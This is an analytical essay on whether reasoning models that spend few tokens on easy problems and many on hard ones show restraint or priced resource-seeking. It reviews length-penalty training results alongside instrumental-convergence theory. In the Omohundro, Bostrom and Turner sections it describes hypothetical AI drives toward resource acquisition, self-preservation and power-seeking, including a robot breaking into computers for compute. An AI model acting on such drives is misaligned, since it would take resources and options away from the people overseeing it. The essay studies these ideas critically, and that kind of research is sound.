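# Do reasoning models that save tokens on easy problems and spend them on hard ones show restraint or priced resource-seeking?

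## Reasoning tokens, length penalties and instrumental convergence

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate work before it answers. Language models produce text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and the tokens in this intermediate work are called reasoning tokens. Each one takes computation, so longer reasoning costs more money and takes more time. Many developers therefore train their models with a length penalty, a term in the reward that lowers the score of longer outputs.

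Models trained this way tend to write little on easy problems and much more on hard ones. *Just Enough Thinking* (Xiang, Blagden and colleagues, 2025) reports a model that used more than five times as many tokens on hard problems as on easy ones. One could describe this as restraint, since the model has learned not to use more computation than a task needs. One could also describe it as priced resource-seeking, in which the model uses computation wherever the likely benefit outweighs the length penalty. The second description connects the pattern to an older argument in AI safety that systems with almost any goal will tend to acquire resources.

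### Training on answers that software can check

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows how a model can come to reason at length. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first version of the model, learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. It attempted problems, software scored the attempts, and training made text like the high-scoring attempts more likely. This works only where software can check the answers. In mathematics, the model had to give its final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that software could compare it with the known solution. In programming, software ran the model's code against test cases. The model also earned a reward for keeping its reasoning inside a pair of "think" tags. Nobody graded the reasoning itself, and the reward did not depend on length.

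The average response grew steadily longer during training anyway, while accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The researchers saw the model go back over earlier steps and try other approaches more and more often. This takes tokens, and it is the obvious reason why longer responses can be more accurate, since the model has a chance to correct its mistakes. Length and accuracy could rise together without one causing the other, but better evidence came late in the run. When DeepSeek raised the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, both the length of the responses and their accuracy jumped.

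The benefit of longer reasoning has limits. According to *SmartThinker* (2026), accuracy usually rises with length up to an intermediate point, then falls. *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy in Qwen3 models varied with length mainly on problems that a model solved only some of the time.

DeepSeek's training algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which several of the length-penalty experiments also use. This group-relative training scores each attempt against other attempts at the same problem. For every question DeepSeek's model wrote 16 attempts. The algorithm took each attempt's reward, subtracted the group's average, and divided the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread:

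$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Training makes an attempt with a positive score $A_i$ more likely in future and an attempt with a negative score less likely. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If 12 of the 16 are right, each right attempt scores +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If all 16 succeed, or all 16 fail, no attempt differs from the average, so the model learns nothing from the group. Some versions of the algorithm don't divide by the standard deviation. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions one, Dr. GRPO, whose designers removed this step because it biased the training.

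The solve rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that are correct, 25% in the first example and 75% in the second. Researchers in this field use it to measure difficulty. It depends on both the model and the problem, so a problem that is hard for a small model may be easy for a larger one.

### Overthinking and the charge for length

The standard example of wasted reasoning is adding 2 and 3. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, gave a range of models this sum. The reasoning models used on average 1,953% more tokens than conventional language models, about twenty times as many, to reach the same answer. One of them, QwQ-32B-Preview, solved the sum 13 times in a single response of 901 tokens. Its first solution was correct and took 39 tokens. In later ones it counted objects, checked the addition by subtraction, and converted the numbers into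 binary and Roman numerals. Xiang and colleagues report that the same sum took more than 10,000 tokens, but the smaller figure is safer because theirs is hard to reconcile with the response that Chen and colleagues print.

Chen and colleagues use the term "overthinking" for heavy computation on simple problems with minimal benefit. They examined responses to three sets of mathematics problems, looking at those that contained a correct answer somewhere. In more than 92% of these, the first solution was already correct, and the rest was checking or repetition.

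Their figures also show why long reasoning is worth keeping for hard problems. On ASDIV, a set of elementary-school word problems, the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview averaged 742 tokens and got 96.9% right, while a conventional model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, averaged 166 tokens and got 95.6% right. On MATH500, which draws on high-school competitions, the reasoning model averaged 2,408 tokens and got 93.0% right, while the conventional one averaged 553 tokens and got 75.4% right. The reasoning model used more than four times as many tokens on each set, and gained about one percentage point on the easy set and nearly eighteen on the hard one. The two models were trained differently, so the comparison is rough, but the contrast is too large to dismiss.

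In this study, token counts already rose with problem difficulty for both QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1's reward included no length penalty, so such a penalty cannot explain the whole pattern.

A reward for correctness alone leaves room for overthinking. A twelfth check of 2 + 3 achieves nothing, but it lowers no score either. *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) gives this tendency of accuracy-based rewards to produce verbose reasoning as the reason why researchers began to put length into the reward. The generic formula is

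$$\text{reward} = \text{correctness} - \text{price} \times \text{length}$$

where correctness is 1 or 0 and length is the number of tokens. He and colleagues use about the plainest version there is, with a price of one divided by the maximum length. If the maximum were 10,000 tokens, each token would cost 0.0001. A right answer of 1,000 tokens would then score 0.9, a right answer of 6,000 tokens 0.4, and a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens −0.1.

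Other designs penalize length only when the answer is right. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a reward that gives a right answer 1 minus a small coefficient times its length, and a wrong answer 0 regardless of length. Xiang and colleagues instead increase the length penalty on problems with a high solve rate, so some of the token savings on easy problems are built into the reward.

"Price" is partly a figure of speech here. It refers to a length penalty in the training reward, which makes long attempts less likely to recur. The penalty no longer applies after training, so if the model still saves tokens, it does so because of a disposition it learned in training.

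### Instrumental convergence

The argument that AI systems will seek resources predates reasoning models. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Acquiring resources is one of them because, as he explains in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), more space, time, free energy and matter help with almost any goal. His usual example is a chess robot whose only goal is to win games. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) argues that because the robot needs computation to run its algorithms, it will develop the subgoal of getting more computing power, by breaking into other computers if need be.

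The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name and form. His instrumental convergence thesis, as stated in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is that some intermediate goals would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Besides resources, he lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement and better technology. The thesis does not require agents to want any of these things for their own sake. *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, compares them to plane tickets, which people buy because they want to get somewhere, not because they have a separate drive to buy tickets. Philosophers still argue about how much of the thesis is true. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* tests it with decision theory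 and derives biases towards certain kinds of choice, such as choices that leave less up to chance.

In Bostrom's version of the thesis, whether an agent keeps acquiring resources depends on what it must give up to get and use them. He imagines an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips. Having made them, it could go on acquiring resources indefinitely to count and re-test them, "if there were no relevant cost to the agent of doing so", because each test would still add some certainty, though less than the one before. Thirteen solutions to 2 + 3, produced under a reward that did not penalize extra checking, look rather like this on the surface. Where resources are hard to get or use, Bostrom expects that agents may often find further acquisition not worthwhile. He allows that an agent may even prefer less knowledge and less intelligence if acquiring more would take too much time, effort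 or processing.

Arbital describes a different sort of exception. An agent might take only the minimum resources its task requires if a bounded effort can satisfy its goals and its design also penalises its impact on the world. Arbital considers such an agent a special case that somebody would have to build on purpose.

None of these writers was discussing length penalties, so applying their argument to reasoning tokens is an inference, though it has some support. Arbital lists computing resources for thought among the things that almost any agent would find useful, and it allows that a system could come to pursue them without understanding why, because training reinforced whatever had worked. But Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind agents that gain control of computers, energy and matter. A model that writes a long answer uses computation that somebody else has made available, and keeps none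 of it once the answer is finished. Even if instrumental convergence explains how a model uses tokens, a further argument is needed to show that the model would try to obtain more of them.

### Two readings of the same thrift

Priced instrumental spending means using a resource as a means to an end until the penalty for the next unit exceeds its expected benefit. At the penalty of 0.0001 per token from the example above, another 1,000 tokens reduce the reward by 0.1, so they are worth using only if they are expected to raise the chance of a right answer by more than ten percentage points. If that chance is already 97%, they can add at most three points. If they would raise it from 20% to 50%, the expected gain is three times the penalty. A model that followed this rule would write little on easy problems and more on hard ones, as long as the extra work helped enough to outweigh the penalty.

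Restraint means a limit on resource use that holds even when the expected gain from using more exceeds the penalty. Low token use alone doesn't show restraint, and neither does a cap imposed by outside software, such as DeepSeek's 32,768-token limit. The model has to limit itself when it could continue. That limit can vary by problem. Hard tasks require a higher minimum than easy ones, so a model with the kind of restraint Arbital describes would also write more on hard problems.

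Both definitions concern behaviour and do not assume that the model wants anything. It is also possible that neither applies and that training only gave the model a habit of writing more when a question looks harder.

Saving tokens on easy problems fits restraint and priced resource-seeking equally well, because extra tokens would barely improve the answer. The two predict different behavior when more tokens would raise the expected reward by more than the length penalty and the model is free to generate them. Suppose a model working on a hard problem has a 70% chance of being right, and 1,000 more tokens would raise this to 90%. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, those tokens add 0.2 to the expected reward, and suppose they incur a length penalty of 0.1. A model engaged in priced resource-seeking would continue. A restrained model would stop and forgo the net gain if its limit is "good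 enough" and 70% meets it. Lowering the length penalty would also distinguish the two, because the first model would use more tokens while a limit of this kind would stay the same.

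## How trained models divide tokens between easy and hard problems

The fivefold difference in tokens between hard and easy problems comes from an experiment with a training method, the Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP). Xiang and colleagues used it to train DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small reasoning model that other researchers had trained on competition mathematics, for another 100 steps.

### The Adaptive Length Penalty

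ALP sets the price of tokens for each group of attempts by the solve rate in that group. Xiang and colleagues use one symbol for two different quantities in their formula. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained three other models with the same method and write it more clearly:

$$\text{reward} = \text{correctness} - \beta \times \text{length} \times \max\left(\text{solve rate}, \tfrac{1}{K}\right)$$

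Here *K* is the number of attempts and β sets the overall strength of the penalty. The 1/*K* term keeps the penalty per token above zero when every attempt fails. With 16 attempts, the penalty per token is sixteen times as large on a problem the model always solves as on one it never solves. The penalty applies to wrong answers as well as right ones. It also rises as the model improves. If training raises the solve rate on a problem from 25% to 75%, the penalty per token on that problem triples.

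In the main run, β was 0.0000001, so the nominal penalty for using 1,000 tokens on a problem the model always solves was only 0.0001, compared with a reward of 1 for a right answer. Such a small penalty can still change behavior because group-relative training rescales small differences in reward.

Xiang and colleagues tested the model on three sets of mathematics problems: MATH-500, the harder OlympiadBench, and the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The model made 64 attempts at each AIME problem and 16 at each of the others, and in the main comparison the researchers stopped every attempt at 4,096 tokens. They pooled the problems, ranked them by solve rate, and found that the model used 21% of its tokens on the easiest half.

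The ALP paper's main measure is the adaptation ratio, the average number of tokens used on the hardest 30% of problems divided by the average on the easiest 30%. The ALP model's ratio was 5.35. On MATH-500 alone, its responses averaged about 500 tokens on problems with a solve rate above 80% and nearly 3,000 on those with a solve rate below 20%.

### Comparison with other length penalties

Xiang and colleagues calculated the same ratio for the starting model and for four models from other teams, which had limited length in different ways.

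R1-Alpha uses a length penalty from *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025) that applies only to correct answers and compares each one's length with that of other correct answers to the same problem. At the strength tested here, a correct answer of average length earns a reward of 0.9, a much shorter one close to 1, and a much longer one close to 0.8. A long answer to a hard problem therefore loses little unless other correct answers to that problem were shorter.

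In *ThinkPrune*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set a token limit instead of penalizing each token, and gave zero reward to any attempt that had not finished within the limit. They tightened the limit over several rounds, in this case from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000.

The last two models come from *L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025), which puts a requested number of tokens in the prompt. L1-Exact loses 0.0003 of reward for every token above or below that number. L1-Max, a further-trained version of L1-Exact, treats the number as a maximum and earns more for a right answer that uses fewer tokens.

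| Model | Treatment of length in training | Adaptation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| ALP | Price per token rises with the solve rate | 5.35 |
| R1-Alpha | Right answers lose reward if longer than other right answers | 4.57 |
| ThinkPrune | Unfinished attempts earn nothing, under a shrinking limit | 2.81 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | No explicit length penalty (the starting model for ALP) | 2.41 |
| L1-Max | Maximum length in the prompt | 1.36 |
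| L1-Exact | Exact length in the prompt | 1.01 |

L1-Exact's ratio follows from its reward, which penalizes finishing early as much as running over. Asked for 4,096 tokens, it wrote roughly 2,900 to 3,000 on problems of every difficulty. The starting model's ratio is more informative. It already used 2.41 times as many tokens on its hardest problems as on its easiest, so ALP strengthened an existing pattern. L1-Max was trained from the same model and became less adaptive, with a ratio of 1.36. That ratio is weak support for Aggarwal and Welleck's description of L1-Max as fitting its token use to problem difficulty, and on some of the test sets L1-Max wrote less on the hardest problems than on those of medium difficulty.

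We can't tell from these figures which penalty produces the most adaptation. Xiang and colleagues lacked the resources to train every method from the same starting point, so they used models that the other teams had published. R1-Alpha and ThinkPrune were trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which other researchers had also used to make DeepScaleR. Xiang and colleagues give no adaptation ratio for that starting model, so some of R1-Alpha's 4.57 may have been there before its training. Still, R1-Alpha came close to ALP even though its reward doesn't use the solve rate.

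### Tokens fell on hard problems too

A higher adaptation ratio suggests that the model moved tokens from easy problems to hard ones, and Xiang and colleagues describe ALP as "reallocating saved tokens to difficult ones". Their own token counts don't show this. They applied ALP to two starting models, with these results:

| | MATH-500 tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | AIME tokens | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
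| DeepScaleR-1.5B, before | 2,326 | 81% | 3,906 | 22% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, after | 646 | 80% | 2,254 | 24% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, before | 2,804 | 72% | 4,007 | 12% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, after | 862 | 81% | 3,331 | 25% |

Both models used fewer tokens on average on both problem sets. DeepScaleR's responses became 72% shorter on MATH-500 and 42% shorter on AIME, but the absolute savings were almost the same, at 1,680 and 1,652 tokens per response. Because MATH-500 responses were shorter to begin with, the ratio of average AIME length to average MATH-500 length rose from 1.7 to 3.5.

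Any ratio of tokens used on hard problems to tokens used on easy ones can rise even when a model saves the same number of tokens on both. If a model uses 3,000 tokens on hard problems and 1,000 on easy ones, its ratio is 3. If every response becomes 500 tokens shorter, the ratio rises to 5. A model that only stopped adding a routine final check to every answer would therefore look more adaptive. The second starting model gives better evidence of selective saving, since its responses became 69% shorter on MATH-500 and only 17% shorter on AIME. But it still used fewer tokens on hard problems than before, so anyone who describes the pattern as resource-seeking has to explain why the model saved less on those problems, rather than why it used more tokens on them.

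The 4,096-token cap probably cut off many AIME attempts before ALP, when the two models averaged 95% and 98% of the cap. It affected the ALP model less because that model wrote less. Arora and Zanette found that a larger related model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, averaged about 14,000 tokens on the 2024 AIME and about 4,000 on MATH-500 with a limit of 32,000. If DeepScaleR behaved similarly, its ratio before ALP would have been well above 2.41 without the cap, and the comparison with 5.35 exaggerates what ALP added.

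The cap also affects the accuracy figures. An attempt cut off at 4,096 tokens usually has no final answer and counts as wrong. A model that writes less finishes more of its attempts, so its accuracy can rise without any improvement in its reasoning. This may explain part of the increase from 12% to 25% on AIME. DeepScaleR's steady accuracy also doesn't prove that the lost tokens were useless, because the original model might have done better with a higher cap.

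One cannot credit the whole saving to the penalty, either. Xiang and colleagues compared the ALP model with its starting point, rather than with a model trained for the same 100 steps without a penalty. They also lowered the token limit. DeepScaleR's earlier training allowed 24,000 tokens, while the ALP paper gives the limit as 16,384 in its text and labels the run "8K" in its results table. A lower limit shortens responses by itself. When the researchers halved the limit for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B from about 8,000 tokens to 4,000 and kept the penalty the same, its average response on AIME fell from 3,331 tokens to 2,740.

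Because the labels conflict, it is unclear whether the ratio of 5.35 and the counts in the table describe the same run. Another test in the paper suggests that they may not. On mixes of MATH-500 and AIME problems, the ALP model's average rose from about 500 tokens with no AIME problems to about 2,200 with 60% AIME problems. That implies roughly 3,300 tokens per AIME problem, far more than the table's 2,254, so the saving on hard problems may have been much smaller than 42%.

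Xiang and colleagues also counted phrases to see what the model had cut. ALP responses in this comparison were 49% as long as the originals. Repeated phrases, planning words such as "first" and "next", and exploratory words such as "suppose" fell about in line with length, to between 45% and 52% of their earlier counts. Checking words fell further, to 34%, and signs of backtracking, such as "wait" and "actually", fell to 38%. Xiang and colleagues say the model largely preserved its planning, but planning words fell about as much as length did. Counts of such common words are a crude measure, though they suggest that the model cut self-correction more than the rest of its reasoning.

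### Training with and without the penalty

Arora and Zanette ran the comparison that the ALP experiment lacks, training models with several penalty strengths, including zero, while keeping the starting model, problems and training method the same. The model trained with the penalty strength used for R1-Alpha used 22% fewer tokens on the 2024 AIME than the model trained without a penalty, and 77% fewer on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. A limit of 32,000 tokens left plenty of room for long answers.

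Responses on MATH and AIME also became shorter than the starting model's in the unpenalized run. Without this run, Arora and Zanette would have attributed the whole reduction to the penalty. They suspect the unpenalized responses became shorter because the models had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs without ever going through reinforcement learning themselves, or because the training problems were too easy.

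Nohara and colleagues applied ALP at a range of strengths and allowed up to 32,000 tokens in testing. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-4B-Base trained without a penalty got 19.5% right and used more than 12,000 tokens per response. The best version trained with ALP got 24.7% right with about 6,600. A model can therefore use far fewer tokens on hard problems and also be more accurate.

The 2025 AIME, the hardest of their mathematics sets, gave the opposite result. Across the versions of Qwen3-4B-Base that they trained, accuracy rose from 13.3% to 21.5% as average length increased, and Qwen3-1.7B also improved with length. On these problems, the penalty was removing tokens that would have helped. The researchers think that even the versions that wrote the most may have written too little for problems this hard.

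### A commercial coding model

Commercial developers report similar patterns but publish less about how they arise. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) compares GPT-5 with GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for programming, on requests from OpenAI's employees. OpenAI ranked the requests by the number of tokens the model generated while working on them. In the bottom tenth, GPT-5-Codex used 93.7% fewer tokens than GPT-5. In the top tenth, it spent about twice as long as GPT-5 reasoning, editing code and testing it.

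OpenAI sorted the turns by tokens rather than by difficulty, and a turn can be short because the task was simple or because the model gave up early. OpenAI doesn't say in its announcement whether both models worked on the same requests. If it sorted each model's turns separately, the figures show only that GPT-5-Codex has a wider spread of token counts. Employees may also have given GPT-5-Codex different work, since OpenAI advertises it as able to work alone for more than seven hours. The figure for the bottom tenth of turns measures tokens, while the figure for the top tenth measures time, which includes waiting for tests to run.

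OpenAI doesn't mention a length penalty for GPT-5-Codex. It says it trained the model on complex engineering tasks, such as building whole projects and large-scale refactoring, which could explain the longer work at the top of the range. A length penalty alone probably wouldn't double it. GPT-5-Codex is a useful example of a product that uses less computation on some tasks and more on others, but it is poor evidence of what a length penalty does.

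The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes how the South Korean company Naver trained its reasoning model to let users control how long it reasons. This training used the L1-Exact penalty for about 300 steps and then L1-Max for about 100, with maximum lengths from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. The original L1 models had low adaptation ratios, so a published length penalty doesn't show that a model adapts well to difficulty.

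### Difficulty for models and difficulty for people

The solve rate is a convenient measure of difficulty because it needs no human judges and changes as the model improves, but it is not independent of length. If wrong attempts tend to be longer than right ones, problems with many wrong attempts will have longer averages whether or not the model responds to difficulty itself. Nohara and colleagues found that wrong attempts were much longer in two of their training runs on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. A token cap strengthens the link, because a long attempt that is cut off before it reaches an answer counts as wrong. Each model also has its own difficulty ranking, so the "hardest 30%" in the ALP comparison contains different problems for different models.

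*Think Smart, Not Hard* (Sheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared how difficult questions about speech, music and other sounds are for models and for people. Human experts had already rated the test's 1,000 questions easy, medium or hard. The researchers gave each question a second label based on how many of four models answered it correctly. The two labels matched for only 273 questions, while about 305 would have matched by chance if the labels were unrelated. Of the 258 questions that people had rated easy, 93 were labeled hard the second time, and 92 of the 232 that people had rated hard were labeled easy.

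The pattern reverses with the choice of difficulty labels. By the model-based labels, one of the paper's models, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B after ordinary group-relative training, averaged 108 tokens on easy questions and 165 on hard ones, a hard-to-easy ratio of 1.5. By the human labels, the same responses averaged 185 tokens on easy questions, 100 on medium ones and 146 on hard ones, a ratio of 0.8.

Sheng and colleagues then trained the model with a reward for shorter correct answers that took the solve rate into account. Like ALP, it gave the model a stronger incentive to be brief on easy questions. By the model-based labels, the averages fell to 52 tokens on easy questions and 57 on hard ones, so the ratio dropped from 1.5 to 1.1, although the researchers describe the result as short reasoning for easy questions and deeper reasoning for hard ones. They also note that their reward tends to push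 length towards zero. When they stopped rewarding further cuts below a minimum length, the averages were 89 and 117. A length penalty that accounts for difficulty therefore does not guarantee a more adaptive model.

These results may not carry over directly to mathematics, because the responses were short answers to multiple-choice questions and the model-based labels pooled four models instead of using one model's repeated attempts. Mathematics also has a way to judge difficulty that doesn't depend on the solve rate, because people decided which problems belong in grade school and which in a competition. Arora and Zanette's savings of 77% on GSM8K and 22% on the AIME follow that ordering.

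## The case that the pattern is ordinary instrumental spending at a price

Omohundro expected AI systems to economize on resources as well as acquire them. If he was right, instrumental convergence predicts that models will save tokens on easy problems, so saving them is not evidence of restraint.

### Efficiency as a drive

*The Basic AI Drives* describes a drive to acquire resources and a drive to use them efficiently. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), Omohundro lists efficiency first among four drives, followed by self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. The efficiency and acquisition drives have the same source, because a system can better pursue a goal that requires resources by obtaining more of them or by wasting less. His chess robot would therefore look for a better search algorithm as well as more computing power. Omohundro points out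 that finding and installing a better algorithm takes resources only once, while the benefit lasts as long as the system does.

He derived a rule for dividing up resources in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007). Two programs share a fixed amount of space, *S*. Each runs faster with more space, though every further unit helps less than the one before. If $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the running times, the total is shortest when

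$$T_1'(s_1) = T_2'(s_2), \qquad s_1 + s_2 = S$$

When space is divided in the best way, one more unit would speed up both programs equally. If one program would gain more from an extra unit, moving a unit to it from the other would shorten the total time. Omohundro calls the general form of this the resource balance principle. At the best allocation, a little more of the resource adds the same expected utility wherever it is used. He applies the principle to the time a system spends on proving different theorems and to the relative sizes of an animal's heart and lungs.

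Omohundro's principle applies easily to reasoning tokens, though he was not discussing them. Suppose a model has 10,000 tokens for two problems. It has almost certainly solved one after 500 tokens, but it is still making progress on the other after 5,000. An equal split would waste thousands of tokens. The principle requires the model to shift tokens to the harder problem until the last token adds the same chance of success on each, which makes the totals very unequal.

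Under a length penalty, unlike a fixed budget, tokens saved on an easy problem do not become available for a hard one. The model does best to stop on each problem when further tokens would add more to the penalty than to the expected reward. This helps explain why token use fell on hard problems as well as easy ones in the ALP results. Priced spending is consistent with that drop as long as the model keeps the tokens that still raise the chance of a right answer by enough to outweigh the penalty, and hard problems should have more of those tokens.

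The theory predicts thrift only where waste has a cost, so overthinking under a reward for correctness alone doesn't count against it.

A more serious difficulty is that Omohundro's agents examine and redesign themselves, whereas a training algorithm adjusts a reasoning model from outside. Omohundro argues that markets and evolution, to which he compares his agents, can remove irrational behavior only where a competitor is already exploiting it. By analogy, a length penalty can remove waste only on the kinds of problem that come up in training. A model might then economize well on competition mathematics and badly on unfamiliar work, even though the same principle underlies its behavior in both cases.

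The theory may also be impossible to disprove, because any token count confirms it if long answers count as acquisition and short ones as efficiency. To be worth testing, it has to predict how many tokens a model will use.

### Two formal models of resource-seeking

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) puts Omohundro's argument in mathematical form. In its model, the universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every time step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each. The resources it puts in a region determine which actions are available there, and an action may use up resources, leave them intact or produce more. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states, and it follows the feasible plan with the highest utility.

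Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems address whether such an agent would leave alone a region it doesn't care about. They define a "cheap lunch" as a course of action in one region that may need resources to carry out, but uses none up permanently and produces new ones along the way. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to make but later return it. If a cheap lunch needs only resources that the agent isn't using elsewhere, at least one optimal plan includes collecting new resources from the region. If those resources also let the agent achieve more elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal plan includes collecting them.

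An agent that does care about the region may still take resources from it. Let Δ*u* be the difference in value between the region's best and worst states, which is the most the agent could lose there. Every optimal plan collects resources from the region if they add more than Δ*u* to what the agent can achieve elsewhere. In a toy example, the agent wants bits set to 1 and values this more in some regions than in others. It can destroy any bit to gain a unit of energy, and it needs a unit to flip another bit. If the only source is a 1 in a low-value region, the agent destroys it to switch on a bit in a higher-value region. If it can destroy a 0 somewhere else instead, it does that and leaves the 1 alone.

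Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that an agent with no preferences about a region will strip it of resources "whenever doing so yields net resources". Anyone who thinks a powerful agent would leave such a region alone therefore has to argue that taking its resources would use up at least as much as it yields, so here too moderation depends on how much the agent would have to use.

They don't discuss penalties on computation, but one can include the length penalty by treating it as a region the agent cares about. The largest possible penalty then serves as Δ*u*. In ALP's main run, the largest nominal penalty on a 16,384-token attempt was about 0.0016. If reasoning raised the chance of a right answer by more than 0.16 percentage points, every optimal plan would include some reasoning. The theorem doesn't cover smaller gains or determine how much reasoning to do.

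The model also leaves out what makes reasoning necessary, because its agent knows what all its actions will lead to and finds the best plan without effort. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the model can't show when an agent of limited ability would start to behave as it describes. They suggest that extending the model to such agents might reveal an incentive to acquire computing power.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied what optimal behavior has in common across many possible reward functions. They used Markov decision processes, mathematical models in which an agent moves from state to state by choosing actions. They defined a state's power as, roughly, how well an agent could do from there on average over a range of reward functions. For example, suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in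 a dead end can expect 1/2, while an agent that can move to either of two states and stay there can expect 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. Turner and colleagues proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to move towards states that leave more options open. Many environments in which the agent can be shut down have these symmetries.

These theorems don't include a penalty for using tokens. In this framework, reward depends on the agent's state, with no separate penalty for any action. The state could include the number of tokens used, but a result about most reward functions wouldn't determine the best answer length under a particular reward function that penalizes tokens. Turner and colleagues also leave the behavior of trained systems to future work. Their results support the general idea that having options is useful for many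 goals, but they don't predict token counts.

### The value of computation

A better fit for reasoning tokens comes from research on how a machine should decide what to think about. In 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald defined the value of a computation as the improvement it is expected to bring to a decision, minus its cost. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write it as

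$$\text{VOC}(c,b) = \mathbb{E}_{b'}\left[\max_{a'} \mathbb{E}[U(a') \mid b'] - \max_{a} \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid b]\right] - \text{cost}(c)$$

Here *b* stands for the agent's current beliefs and *b′* for its beliefs after computation *c*. Each "max" term is the expected utility of the action that looks best under those beliefs. The agent should carry out the computation with the highest value, and stop thinking when none has a positive value. A computation that cannot affect the choice of action has negative value once the time and other resources it uses are counted. Bostrom similarly notes that, in the standard models, information has no value if the agent knows it will never affect a decision.

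De Sabbata and colleagues built this idea into the training of language models by treating each reasoning token as a computation. A chain of reasoning received a higher reward the more it raised the model's chance of producing the correct answer, minus a penalty proportional to its length. For each question, the model wrote four chains, and the researchers trained it on those with above-average rewards. After five rounds, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 146 tokens across the test sets. The same model averaged 215 tokens, with about the same accuracy, when trained with an older method that selects chains only for reaching the right answer.

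To see whether the model had learned to adapt or merely to write less, the researchers separated the questions the original model could answer without reasoning from those it could not. All the methods produced shorter reasoning on the easier questions, and training on the value of computation widened the gap in length between easier and harder questions. The experiment shows that a model can learn something like the behavior the theory recommends when researchers design the reward for that purpose. It is weaker evidence about models trained with an ordinary length penalty, which may have learned something cruder.

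### When to stop

The same reasoning gives a precise rule for a simple length penalty. Let *p*(*n*) be the chance of a right answer after *n* thousand reasoning tokens, *V* the reward for a right answer, and *λ* the price of a thousand tokens. The expected reward is

$$V\,p(n) - \lambda n$$

A small increase in *n* adds *V p′*(*n*) per thousand tokens and costs *λ*. While the benefit is larger than the cost, more reasoning raises the expected reward. The best stopping point is therefore where the two are equal:

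$$V\,p'(n) = \lambda$$

If *V p′*(0) is below *λ*, even the first tokens have an expected benefit below their price, so the best choice is to answer at once. When the price is the same for every problem, the last token spent on each has the same expected benefit, as Omohundro's principle requires.

This rule assumes diminishing returns. Suppose a model has no chance of solving a problem until it has used 5,000 tokens, at which point the chance jumps to 60%. At a price of 0.02 per thousand tokens, the attempt costs 0.1 and has an expected reward of 0.6, so it is clearly worth making, even though none of the first 4,000 tokens adds anything by itself. A model that continued only when its next few tokens were worth their price would stop immediately.

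In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) measured how much this kind of shortsightedness can matter. Their simulated agent had to predict which of two outcomes would occur. It could first collect up to 29 pieces of evidence, each of which lowered its score by a fixed amount. A correct prediction then added 1 to its score, and a wrong one subtracted 1. If all underlying probabilities are equally plausible at the start, one piece of evidence raises the agent's chance of being right from 50% to 67%. The second adds nothing, since it either confirms the prediction or produces a tie. A third raises the average chance to 70%. An agent that looks one step ahead will stop after the first piece, even if collecting two more would raise its expected score. In the experiment, a method that also took account of the value of complete information did 20% better on average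 than the shortsighted rule.

Some reasoning problems probably have the same shape, since a proof may be no closer to completion after a thousand tokens of failed approaches. The rule above is still a useful guide to the average over many attempts, where the chance of success often rises quickly and then levels off. But a model that stops early on a hard problem may have misjudged the value of continuing, so early stopping doesn't by itself show a limit on resource use.

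### A worked example

A simple curve with diminishing returns is

$$p(n) = a\left(1 - e^{-n/\tau}\right)$$

Here *a* is the highest chance of success the model can reach, however long it thinks, and *τ* sets how slowly it gets there. After *τ* thousand tokens, the chance has reached 63% of *a*. Putting this curve into the stopping rule gives

$$n^* = \tau \ln\left(\frac{V a}{\lambda \tau}\right)$$

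whenever *Va* is greater than *λτ*, and zero otherwise.

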